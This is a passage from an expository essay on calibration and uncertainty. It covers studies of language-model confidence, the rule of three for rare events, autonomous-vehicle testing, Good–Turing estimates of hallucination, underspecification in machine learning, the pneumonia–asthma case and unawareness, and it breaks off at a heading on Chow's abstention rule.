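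Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on questions about science, law-school logic puzzles and other material. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and they were right 79% of the time. Like people, they were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. To vary difficulty alone, the researchers gave each model a person's sex and minimum current age, then asked it to guess the person's age at death and the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years. They took the true probability from official life tables. For a one-year margin, stated confidence averaged 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. For a twenty-year margin, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%.

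Random error can produce this hard–easy effect without a bias towards confidence. If stated confidence follows the true chance of success only loosely, it will fall too little on hard questions and rise too little on easy ones. The results fit this explanation. Five of the models were reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, and their ECE was 3.7 points. For the six other models, the correlation was 0.48 and the ECE was 15 points. Some models may have seen the life tables in training, so they could do worse on similar questions with less familiar data.

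Whether word probabilities are better calibrated than stated confidence seems to depend on the model and the prompt. For the three models that Michael and colleagues could compare, the two had similar calibration errors, though stated confidence was often slightly better. But these models had written out their reasoning first. Once a model has written that the answer should be C, the word probability of C will be high whether or not the reasoning was sound. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, gave nearly the maximum more than 90% of the time when asked simply for a percentage. Their word probabilities were much better than these percentages at separating right answers from wrong ones.

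Some of this overconfidence arises when the model reports its confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a network's internal activity to estimate how likely its answer is to be right, then alters that activity so that the stated confidence matches the estimate. This substantially reduced calibration error in every model tested, so the networks contained usable information about their accuracy that their stated confidence did not reflect. Stated confidence can also change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, told three models to answer as an expert, a layperson, or a member of a particular race, gender or age group. The models' confidence shifted in line with stereotypes, while their accuracy stayed the same.

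A newer model showed some ability to rank unsolved problems by how likely it was to solve them. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. It then gave a probability for each and attempted the 87 that remained after an audit. When a conjecture it settled was paired with one it did not, the settled one had the higher probability about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is evidence of resolution, not calibration, because the ranking would be the same if every probability were 30 points too high.

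### People and models on the same questions

ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, and to one human volunteer, who had a minute per question and could use the internet. Some questions were nearly impossible to answer without having been in the right place, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had Brier scores of 0.103, and the volunteer scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random and always states 25%.

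Gemini and the volunteer had similar scores at the top, but Gemini was right on 82.7% of the questions and the volunteer on 70.5%. The uncertainty term in Murphy's formula is 0.143 for Gemini's answers and 0.208 for the volunteer's. Confidence judgements brought the volunteer's score about 50% below this term, and Gemini's only 28% below it. The volunteer knew fewer answers but had a better idea of which of their own answers were right. One volunteer cannot represent people in general, but the comparison shows that a Brier score depends on knowledge as well as confidence. On the questions that nobody could be expected to answer, the models generally stated about 25% confidence, although they guessed right more often than that.

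*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025), a larger comparison, found a much clearer human advantage. Five models and a large online sample of people answered newly generated yes-or-no reasoning questions. The people were right 66% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o, and their average confidence was 70%. The models overestimated their accuracy by 20 to 60 percentage points. People who were completely certain did about as badly as the better models, and were right only 81% of the time. But people who put their chance at 50% were right 54% of the time, whereas the models became more overconfident as their stated confidence fell.

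Sun and colleagues compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know little about a subject overrate themselves most. A less dramatic explanation is that the models' stated confidence fell within a narrow range near the top of the scale. For GPT-4o and o1, a 10-point drop in confidence corresponded to a drop of about 25 points in accuracy. A figure of 85% from such a model may be far too high and still be a useful warning, much as the hospital could use its model's 5% once it knew that this meant 12%. A user who has not seen the model's record cannot make that correction. When people saw a model's answer, their accuracy rose by 5.6 to 7 percentage points, but their overconfidence also rose by 4.2 points. When they saw the model's stated confidence as well, their overconfidence rose by 7.6 points.

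*GRACE* (2025) compared teams of people with models on quiz questions whose clues appeared one at a time, so players had to decide when to answer. On most questions, every human team was more than 50% likely to answer when it had the right answer in mind, while the models stayed below 45%. The models were also more confident than people when they were wrong. As more clues appeared, people with the right answer became more likely to give it, while models became less likely to. Extra evidence should on average make a right answer more probable, so these models did not benefit from information they already had. The models in both of these 2025 studies are now old, so neither result shows how the best current systems would compare with people.

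### When the cases change

A forecaster who is calibrated on one set of cases may not be calibrated on another. Suppose a hospital's model is calibrated in winter, when 20% of patients are infected, but the rate falls to 5% in summer. If infected patients have the same symptoms as before, the doctor can correct the model's forecasts with Bayes' rule. The overall odds of infection have fallen from 20/80 to 5/95, so the doctor should multiply each patient's odds by 4/19. If the model gives a patient a 60% chance of infection, or odds of 1.5, the corrected odds are 6/19, or a 24% chance. At 60% the doctor would treat without testing, but at 24% the laboratory test is worth about 4.7.

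This correction works only if the hospital knows the new rate and nothing else has changed. If a new strain rarely causes a fever, the model's figures will be wrong by different amounts for different patients. Temperature scaling has a similar limit, because the number that corrects a model's probabilities on one set of examples may be wrong for another set.

Language models' assessments of their own answers can also be informative on familiar kinds of questions and less so on unfamiliar ones, according to earlier evidence cited in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026). The paper argues for replacing language models in some fields, and stressing their faults helps that argument, but the life-expectancy results are consistent with the earlier evidence. A developer who saw only the questions with a twenty-year margin would conclude that the models were underconfident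 and raise their confidence figures by about 11 points. On the questions with a one-year margin, those figures were already about 25 points too high, so the correction would increase the error.

People's calibration does not always transfer between tasks either. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) trained people to give better probabilities and found a modest improvement on several related tasks but none on two others. Weather forecasters see new outcomes every day, so they can notice when their probabilities stop matching the weather. A model's developers have to collect recent outcomes themselves and compare them with the model's probabilities.

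## Rare events and the limits of data

Comparing probabilities with outcomes works well for common events such as infections, but some important events almost never happen. If a hospital has given a new drug to 300 patients and none has died of a reaction, the observed death rate is zero, but this does not show that the drug cannot kill.

### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that the drug kills a patient, and assume that patients react independently. The chance that n patients all survive is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 1%, all 300 patients would survive about 5% of the time, and a higher p would make that even less likely. Statisticians often rule out any rate that would give such a clean record less than a 5% chance. The highest rate left is the 95% upper bound:

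(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. The rule also applies to a model that has classified 3,000 scans without a mistake. The model's error rate could still be 1 in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 mistakes in a million scans.

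The bound is the highest rate that fits the record, and the likely rate may be much lower. With a uniform prior, Bayes' rule gives a 1/3,002 chance of a mistake on the next scan. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn that using the upper bound to be cautious can lead to bad decisions. Suppose treatment with the new drug has the usual loss of 10, and a fatal reaction adds 2,000. At a death rate of 1%, the expected loss of treatment is 30, so the doctor should not treat a patient with a 20% chance of infection. But if similar drugs kill about one patient in 10,000, and there is no reason to think this one is different, the expected loss is about 10.2 and the doctor should treat the patient.

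*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the rule can also mislead when people add or compare risks. If none of ten possible complications has occurred in 300 patients, the bound for each is 1%, and the bounds add up to 10%. But the same 300 patients had none of the ten complications, so the bound for having any of them is also 1%. Or suppose one operation has had no deaths in 300 patients and another has had one death in 300. Someone who uses the rule for the first and the observed rate for the second will get 1% and 0.33%, and will wrongly conclude that the operation with the death is safer.

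### Test-driving

In a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked whether test drives could show that self-driving cars are safe. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on US roads in 2013, or about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence. The rule of three gives the same answer, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than twelve years to cover that distance.

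Even a very safe fleet could easily fail this test. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers has only a 5% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. The chance is 22% for a fleet twice as safe and 74% for one ten times as safe. After a single death, the fleet would need about 435 million miles in total to show that its death rate is no higher than the human rate. To estimate its own death rate to within 20%, it would need to drive until about 96 people had died, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. These figures assume that the cars stay the same, but developers keep changing the software.

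No individual driver could pass such a test either. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year for fifty years covers 600,000 miles, so a lifetime without a fatal crash is very weak evidence that they are safer than average. We know the death rate for human driving precisely only because so many people drive.

Less serious events provide evidence much sooner. Kalra and Paddock give a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a system matches the human rate. But a low injury rate does not guarantee a low death rate, because a system might avoid ordinary collisions and still fail badly in a rare situation.

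The choice of human baseline also matters. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a mailing list on system safety, criticises comparisons that count only crashes for which the autonomous vehicle was mostly at fault, or only paid insurance claims. It also objects to comparing driving in low-risk conditions with averages that include high-risk ones. For example, if people cause 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles on quiet streets in good weather, a fleet that causes 0.8 there is more dangerous than human drivers, even though it looks safer than the national average. More miles of the same kind would not correct this error. The message adds that overall rates can hide particular kinds of harm, such as a shift of risk from one group of people to another.

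Waiting for proof also has a drawback. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) notes that it may be impossible to measure the safety of driverless cars accurately until a great many of them are on the road. Allowing them early might help them improve faster and save more lives overall, but the public could turn against the whole industry after a crash.

### Estimating what has not turned up

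The rule of three concerns a single event that someone has already thought of. The hospital may also want to know how often it will see a disease that is not yet in its records. Suppose it has records of 1,000 patients, and 50 of them have a disease that appears only once. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and which also bears Alan Turing's name, is the number of observations of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total:

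share of future observations that will be of unseen kinds ≈ 50/1,000 = 5%

This works because the next patient is in almost the same position as a patient chosen at random from the 1,000. Exactly 50 of those patients have a disease that appears in none of the other 999 records, so the chance of picking one of them is 5%.

The hospital can thus estimate how much it has not seen without knowing what is missing. Feduzi's doctor, who judged how complete the information was by going through the usual questions, had no such measure. But the estimate doesn't show whether the missing diseases are dangerous. It also depends on how the hospital sorts its cases. If the hospital counts every distinct combination of age, temperature and symptoms as a separate kind, nearly every patient will be unique and the estimate will be close to 100%. The estimate also assumes that future patients come from the same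 population, so it can fail under the kind of change that disrupted the hospital's winter model.

The estimate may also be inaccurate in a small sample. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) shows that, with 95% confidence, the error is at most 3√(ln 80/n) for n observations, which is 20 percentage points for 1,000 observations and 0.6 points for a million. The bound is very cautious because it covers every possible population, and the usual error is much smaller. Unseen diseases may remain even when the estimate is zero. If all 3,000 patients so far have had diseases that appear many times, the Good–Turing estimate is zero, but by the rule of three, up to 1 in 1,000 future patients could have a new disease.

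### Facts that appear once in the training text

Kalai and Vempala use the Good–Turing estimate to explain some of the false statements, called hallucinations, that language models produce. They consider arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts, such as that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. If the training text does not include that fact, the model cannot distinguish it from countless false statements about other people and other lunches.

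The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that half of the arbitrary facts in the training text appear exactly once. By the Good–Turing estimate, about half of the facts in new text of the same kind will not have appeared in training.
2. A calibrated model gives statements about the same probability as they have in such text. It must therefore produce unseen statements about half the time.
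3. Almost all plausible unseen statements are false, and the model cannot pick out the few true ones.
4. The model will therefore produce false statements almost half the time.

The exact result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

rate of false statements ≥ M − C − 3e⁻ˢ/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

Here M is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by n, the number of training documents. C is the model's miscalibration, and e⁻ˢ is the largest possible ratio of true statements to false ones. With a million documents, a million false statements for each true one, δ = 1% and M = 50%, at least 49% of a perfectly calibrated model's statements of this kind will be false. If the model's miscalibration is 40 percentage points, the minimum falls to about 9%.

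The result assumes that each training document contains at most one such fact, that all of those facts are true, and that the documents are independent samples from a world that does not change. It also assumes that the model writes without a prompt and that, after training, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, though Kalai and Vempala also prove versions with weaker forms of this last condition. Calibration here concerns how often the model produces a statement, whereas the confidence figures discussed earlier concern whether an answer is right. A model could therefore avoid these falsehoods by repeating only facts from its training text, and still state well-calibrated confidence when asked about them.

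Kalai and Vempala say that their result does not make hallucination inevitable, despite their paper's title, "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate." The result applies to models trained only to predict text, and later training can reduce false statements by making the model less calibrated in their sense. The result also doesn't explain invented book titles very well, because most real titles appear many times in the training text. Arithmetic errors need another explanation too, since a model could learn the rules.

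Later work supports the general relationship but not its use as an exact formula. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found that deliberately making models favour well-learned facts reduced hallucination, by an amount that varied greatly with the model and the data. *Innovation* (2026) separates the conclusion that a calibrated model must produce some falsehoods if the share of unseen facts exceeds an error term from the conclusion that their rate will roughly equal that share. No one can prove a much higher rate in general, because Kalai and Vempala describe a simple calibrated program whose rate of false statements never exceeds the Good–Turing estimate.

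### Learning the odds by sampling

People also learn about rare events from limited experience. A parent can read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a certain vaccine, while a doctor may have vaccinated hundreds of children without seeing a seizure. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues suggest in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004) that this difference helps explain why doctors and patients disagree.

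One hundred students chose between pairs of gambles. Half read the odds. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see sample results before choosing one to play for money. Twenty-five students from each group made each choice in the table, and the gamble on the left always has the higher average payoff.

| Better gamble on average | Alternative | Chose the better gamble after reading the odds | Chose it after sampling |
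|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4 points | 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of 4 | 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of 32 | 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of 32 | 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 12% |

Students who sampled acted as if rare events were rarer than they are. They mostly passed up the small chance of winning 32 points and accepted the small chance of losing 32. Students who read the odds acted as if rare events were more common than they are, as prospect theory predicts. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the theory in 1979 to describe how people choose between gambles with stated odds.

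Small samples explain much of the difference. The typical student pressed the buttons only 15 times. In the choice between 3 points and a 10% chance of 32, the typical student drew from the risky button seven times, and the chance of missing a 10% event in seven draws is 0.9⁷, or 48%. Of the 25 students, 18 never saw the 32. Larger samples are still lopsided. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times, about 392 will see a 10% event fewer than the expected two times, and 323 will see it more than twice. Hertwig and colleagues also found that the later half of a student's draws predicted 75% of choices, compared with 59% for the earlier half. A rare event is less likely to be recent, so giving more weight to later draws would also reduce its influence.

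### Disputes over the cause

Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, argue that small samples explain almost all of the apparent underweighting of rare events. In the last row of the table, if 100 people press each button eight times, about 73 will see only zeros from the gamble on 32 and at least one 3 from the other. Choosing the gamble on 3 is sensible for them and does not show that they underweight rare events. When Fox and Hadar reanalysed the original data using the frequencies each student had seen, most choices fitted prospect theory. They then repeated the experiment with 46 students and asked them to estimate the odds. The estimates were very close to the observed frequencies, and 63% of choices fitted prospect theory based on those estimates.

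But small samples may not be the only cause. Barron and Ursino (2013) argue in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* that people underweight rare events even apart from sampling error. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*. Small samples were the largest cause, as Fox and Hadar had said, but a difference remained when the researchers nearly eliminated sampling error. They found signs that people weighted the odds differently after sampling, but only in choices between a risky option and a safe one.

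Klingebiel and Zhu (2022) point out in *Sample decisions with description and experience* that a sample and a stated probability are different information even when the percentages match. They imagine a manager who can keep an old product that returns $2 million or launch a new one. Of five similar launches, one returned $12 million and four returned nothing. The new product is better on average if its chance of success is above 16.7%. A manager who knows that the chance is 20% can be sure that the new product is better on average. One who has seen only the five launches, and starts from a uniform prior, should still see a 26% chance that the old product is better on average. In their experiments, people gave small probabilities less weight when they read a record of samples than when they read exact odds, and less still when they drew the samples themselves.

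This explains some of the behaviour but doesn't necessarily justify it. With the same uniform prior, the new product has a 2/7 chance of success and an average return of about $3.4 million. A manager who cares only about the average should still launch it.

### Language models and the same gambles

Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, had GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and 110 people make repeated choices. Each person or model did one task of 100 rounds and saw the results of both options after every round. In one task, the safe option always gave 0 points, and the risky one gained 1 point 90% of the time and lost 10 otherwise. The risky option loses 0.1 points on average, but people chose it 71% of the time and the models 74 to 90% of the time, depending on the model and how it received the history of earlier rounds.

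A typical run of 100 rounds includes about ten large losses, so too few draws cannot be the main explanation here. The models chose whichever option had just paid more in 78 to 91% of their choices, compared with 67% for people. After a large loss, the models avoided the risky option for one round and then went back to it. People were least cautious three rounds after a large loss and then gradually became more cautious, perhaps because they were looking for a pattern. The models still favoured the latest result when every prompt included the full history, although a simple average of that history would have identified the better option.

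Some newer models use such records much better. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people either stated odds or a list of 20 or 100 past results. Leading reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 usually chose the option with the better average payoff, and changed their choices only moderately when they had a list instead of the odds. Conversational models and most of the smaller open reasoning models changed their choices a great deal. People moved closer to the best average choice when they read the lists. The study used only three basic pairs of gambles, and a reader given a finished list cannot stop sampling too soon, so it does not directly test how models handle rare events they have to discover.

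### Rare cases and general knowledge

People can often handle situations they have never seen. A driver who has never seen a mattress in the road knows that it will not move out of the way, and a doctor can recognise a rare disease from a textbook description. The doctor therefore has an advantage over a model trained only on one hospital's records, which has no other information to use when a new disease appears. The doctor's knowledge works like the prior based on similar drugs, which gave a better estimate of the new drug's risk than data from 300 patients could.

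General knowledge helps more with some rare cases than with others. Kalai and Vempala distinguish arbitrary facts from systematic ones, such as 17 being less than 252,395, which anyone who knows the rules can work out. How to avoid a mattress is largely systematic. Whether a new drug kills one patient in 5,000 is closer to arbitrary, because theory may suggest a danger, but finding out usually requires counting deaths. On such questions, a doctor with no relevant data is not much better off than the hospital's model.

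Broadly trained language models also have textbooks in their training data, so they share at least part of the doctor's advantage. They can also draw on written accounts of far more rare events than one person could experience. It is less clear whether they apply this knowledge as well as people do when a case differs from anything in their training data. Kalai and Vempala suggest that people avoid inventing facts because they know which statements they can and cannot work out, and that models might be able to represent the same distinction, but their paper does not test this. A good test would use new cases, since a model may have read about familiar ones, and would include some in which general knowledge points to the wrong answer.

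Written accounts also misrepresent how often rare events happen. Newspapers report plane crashes but not safe landings, so a model that learned the odds of a crash from news stories alone would greatly overestimate them. Accident statistics would correct the error for both the model and a person who reads the same newspapers.

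## Problems that more of the same data cannot settle

A hospital that keeps records for long enough will eventually see even a rare drug reaction. Other questions stay unanswered however many records it collects, because the new records are uninformative in the same way as the old ones. Several rules may fit all the records equally well, the records may omit something that affected patients' outcomes, or the truth may be something nobody has considered.

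### Circles and squares

Suppose a program learns to sort images into groups A and B from 10,000 examples. Every example from group A shows a red circle, and every example from group B shows a blue square. The rule "circles go in A" fits all the examples, and so does "red things go in A". If the two rules start out equally probable, Bayes' theorem leaves them equally probable, because each predicts every label with certainty. Another 10,000 such images would not change this, but a single correctly labelled blue circle would eliminate one of the rules.

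This problem is underspecified, meaning that several rules fit the training data equally well but disagree on new cases. The uncertainty about which rule is right is epistemic, but only examples from a different source will reduce it. An ordinary test will not reveal the disagreement, because if the developers hold back 1,000 of the images for testing, both rules will score 100% on them.

A program that picks one of the rules must therefore rely on something besides the data. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues this with two mathematical functions that fit the same training points. One looks contrived, but without a prior preference there is no formal reason to choose the other. A program that considers only functions of one form will do well if the true function has that form and badly if it has the other.

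English grammar provides a more realistic case. To turn "The dog can swim" into a question, a speaker could move the first auxiliary verb to the front or move the auxiliary verb of the main clause. Both rules give "Can the dog swim?" They give different results for "The dog that is barking can swim", which the first rule turns into "Is the dog that barking can swim?" As *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) explains, a model that learns the wrong rule from sentences that fit both will score 100% on more such sentences and 0% on sentences where the rules differ. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) examined 79 language models with perfect scores on sentences that fit both rules. On sentences where the rules differ, the models split into two clusters, one for each rule.

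Ambiguous sentences can still influence which rule a model learns. In one experiment in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), 90% of the training sentences were of a type that tends to teach the correct rule. Most of the six-layer networks learned it perfectly, but some learned the wrong one. The networks differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices during training.

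### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, looked for the same problem in practical systems. They trained each type of model several times on the same data, usually changing only the random seed, and confirmed that the versions scored similarly on ordinary test cases. They then gave each version stress tests, which are cases chosen to differ from the training data in a particular way.

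Fifty versions of an image classifier had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary images (mean 75.9%, standard deviation 0.1 percentage points), but their accuracy varied much more on heavily pixelated images (mean 19.7%, standard deviation 2.4 points). In another experiment, versions of a model for detecting diabetic eye disease had nearly identical calibration on photographs from the four types of camera used in training, but two of them had clearly different calibration on a fifth type. A clinic with the fifth type of camera could not have learned which version to trust from any number of photographs taken with the other four.

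D'Amour and colleagues also tested 100 language models that had to work out whom a pronoun referred to. Each was right between 96.0% and 96.5% of the time. On sentences where the grammar alone gave the answer, the researchers measured the correlation between each model's tendency to link "she" with a profession and the share of women in that profession. It ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Some models relied heavily on gender even though they did not need to do so to get a high score.

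There is little direct evidence about larger models, because training one many times is expensive. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports three training runs of a 3-billion-parameter language model. The average score over a range of tasks varied by 0.5 points between runs, and the score on a grammar test by 1.6 points. These differences are modest, though three runs could easily miss larger ones. Average scores can also hide disagreement about individual cases. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives an example in which two versions of a language model are each right 60% of the time but share only 20% of their predictions.

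Comparisons between different large models show that a good overall score is still weak evidence of which cues a model uses. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 models that match images with text. One task was to tell city cars from country cars when both the background and a nearby object, such as a cow, could be misleading. Three models scored between 83% and 85% on a standard image test, but 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on their worst combinations of car, background and object. These models differed in design and training data as well as in their random seeds, so the comparison does not repeat the 2020 experiment.

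Performance on those hardest combinations had almost no correlation with the number of parameters (0.05) but a moderate one with the amount of training data (0.41). Carefully selected data also did better than unfiltered data, by up to 25 percentage points for collections of similar size. This is consistent with the example of the circles and squares, because larger or better-chosen collections probably include more unusual combinations, such as country cars in cities, which serve the same purpose as the blue circle.

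*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents 124 questions about real images with misleading cues, such as an umbrella held in sunshine. All 15 models tested, including OpenAI's o3, did worse than random guessing. The researchers had chosen the questions from the mistakes of another model, GPT-4o, which partly explains the low scores, and the tested models are now old. Further training on varied misleading images raised a small model's accuracy from 35.2% to 78.4% on cues it had not met in that training, but its overall performance fell by 14%. A model that ignores such cues loses some information, because umbrellas usually do mean rain.

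The same tradeoff affects attempts to remove particular cues. In *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), a small open model reported an absent object in 56 to 65% of images designed to suggest it. A method for unlearning misleading associations reduced the rate to between 12 and 23%, but the paper notes that surroundings can also help a model recognise objects that are present.

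### How people choose between rules

People have an advantage on some of these problems. D'Amour and colleagues note that many of the changes that make image classifiers fail are not difficult for people. With the circles and squares, a person could also ask what the sorting is for. Shape matters if the objects have to fit through holes in a box, and colour matters if they are paint samples. A person who can experiment could paint a circle blue and try it in the box. A person who does not know the purpose and cannot experiment has no better grounds for choosing than the program.

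Developers make a similar mistake when they take a high test score to mean that a model has learned the intended rule. The score is equally good evidence for any other rule that gives the same answers on the test. Ten times as many test cases from the same source would make the score more precise but would not show which rule the model had learned.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recall in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that one program learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death. The pattern was real because doctors usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that fewer of them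 died than in the general population. One of the datasets described 14,199 patients by 46 features, including age, heart rate and blood tests, but not whether a patient had gone to intensive care.

Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20% would die at home, and that every asthma patient in the records had intensive care. The records then give the first probability below, but the hospital needs the second to decide whom to send home:

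- P(death | asthma, intensive care) = 5%
- P(death | asthma, sent home) = 20%

A model trained on the records will predict a 5% risk of death for a new asthma patient. If the hospital sends home everyone whose predicted risk is below 8%, it will send home the asthma patients, and a fifth of them will die.

No confidence score based on these records would reveal the problem. The model's 5% is correct for patients who receive the usual care, so the model will be well calibrated on further patients from the same hospital. Ten times as many records would make the estimate more precise but leave it at 5%. Retraining with different random seeds would not help either, because every version that predicts the records well has to learn the same pattern. D'Amour and colleagues call this kind of failure structural and distinguish it from underspecification, where identically trained models behave differently.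 Another example they give is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things that the photographs did not show, and their marks would be absent when the classifier had to make the first judgement.

Adding a column for treatment to the pneumonia records would show whether any asthma patients went home. If none did, the records still could not show how many would have died at home. The hospital could find out by sending some home at random, but that would be unethical. Caruana and colleagues observe that researchers therefore usually have to learn from the data available rather than the data they would want.

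Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous and that asthma patients receive aggressive treatment. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. Someone who knows this can see that the low death rate results from the treatment and is no reason to withhold it. The purpose of the prediction also matters. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* says the pattern is "not necessarily right or wrong". An insurer forecasting deaths under existing care could use it, but a hospital deciding whom to admit could not.

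The doctors' knowledge helped only because someone could read the rule. Neural networks were the most accurate models in the original study, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients because they could not tell what other patterns the networks had learned. They chose logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a visible weight. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct the weight for asthma by hand.

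Even these researchers overlooked similar patterns. About two decades later, a more readable model trained on the same records also assigned a lower risk of death to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected early and aggressive care was again responsible. People can make the original mistake without a model. A hospital manager who looked only at death rates might conclude that asthma patients did not need intensive care.

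### Possibilities nobody has considered

In the asthma case, people at least knew that treatment could affect survival. In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), Steele and Stefánsson discuss decisions in which a person is unaware of a relevant possibility. They count a person as aware of a possibility if she could take it into account in the decision without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. Unawareness therefore includes both lacking a concept, as early industrialists lacked the concept of the greenhouse effect, and failing to think of something familiar.

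Steele and Stefánsson give an example from Australia in the 1920s, where conservationists released a moth to control prickly pear, an invasive cactus. They imagine a conservationist who considers only two possibilities, that the moth will eat the cactus and that it will not. She does not consider that it might eat native plants and become a pest itself. The real moth eradicated the cactus, but some other species introduced to Australia caused trouble.

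The conservationist could first test the moth on native plants in a greenhouse. But she has no probability or loss for an attack on native plants, so she cannot work out the test's real value. Her calculation would put it at zero, because nothing in her table of losses depends on the test. Bayes' rule will not correct the omission, because it only moves probability among the possibilities already on the list. Similarly, a classifier with three diseases to choose from divides 100% of the probability among them, even when the patient has a fourth.

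One proposal is to add a catch-all possibility, "something else", and give it some probability. Steele and Stefánsson cite Chloé de Canson for the view that a rational person would always do this. They object that nobody could say what the catch-all contains. If it covers every possibility the person has not thought of, defining it requires a complete set of possibilities from which to subtract the ones she knows, and there may be no such set. Steele and Stefánsson accept that people often reason about things they can describe only vaguely, and they allow a more modest catch-all for whatever a person thinks she may have left out.

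The modest version still leaves open how bad "something else" would be. Suppose a doctor gives a patient a 20% chance of having the infection, a 75% chance of being healthy and a 5% chance of having something else. The 5% might come from a Good–Turing estimate. Treating the patient for the infection leads to a loss of 10 in the first two cases and an unknown loss X in the third. A specialist could recognise and treat the other illness, reducing that loss to 10, so consulting one is worth 0.05 × (X − 10). This is 1 if X is 30 and 50 if X is 1,010, and the doctor cannot choose between these figures without some idea of what the illness is. *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, an essay on doing good under this kind of ignorance, similarly argues that the possibilities we know of put few constraints on how to model the rest.

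People can take precautions when they know where surprises are likely. A conservationist today knows that introduced species have caused unexpected harm, so she has a reason to start with a small trial even if she cannot say what might go wrong. A classifier with a fixed list of diseases cannot allow for an unlisted one unless its developers provide a way to do so. They could add an "other" category, but the examples they use to train it will come from illnesses that someone has already thought of.

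People also often fail to take such precautions. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, the decision-makers did not consider the climate, so they made what now looks like the right choice without knowing one of the best reasons for it. The doctor who never thought to ask about travel was unaware in a more ordinary sense, because he or she knew, as any doctor does, that infections vary by region, but did not think of it. A language model is not restricted to a fixed list of diseases, and may have been trained on text about more of them than any doctor has read about. It could still omit the right disease from its diagnosis and name it only when someone asks what else the illness might be.

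## Declining to answer when information is insufficient

Developers can let a classifier with a fixed list of diseases abstain instead of choosing one. The system might then display "I don't know" or pass the patient to a specialist. Someone still has to decide what to do about the patient, so a system that abstains too often is not much use.

### Chow's rule

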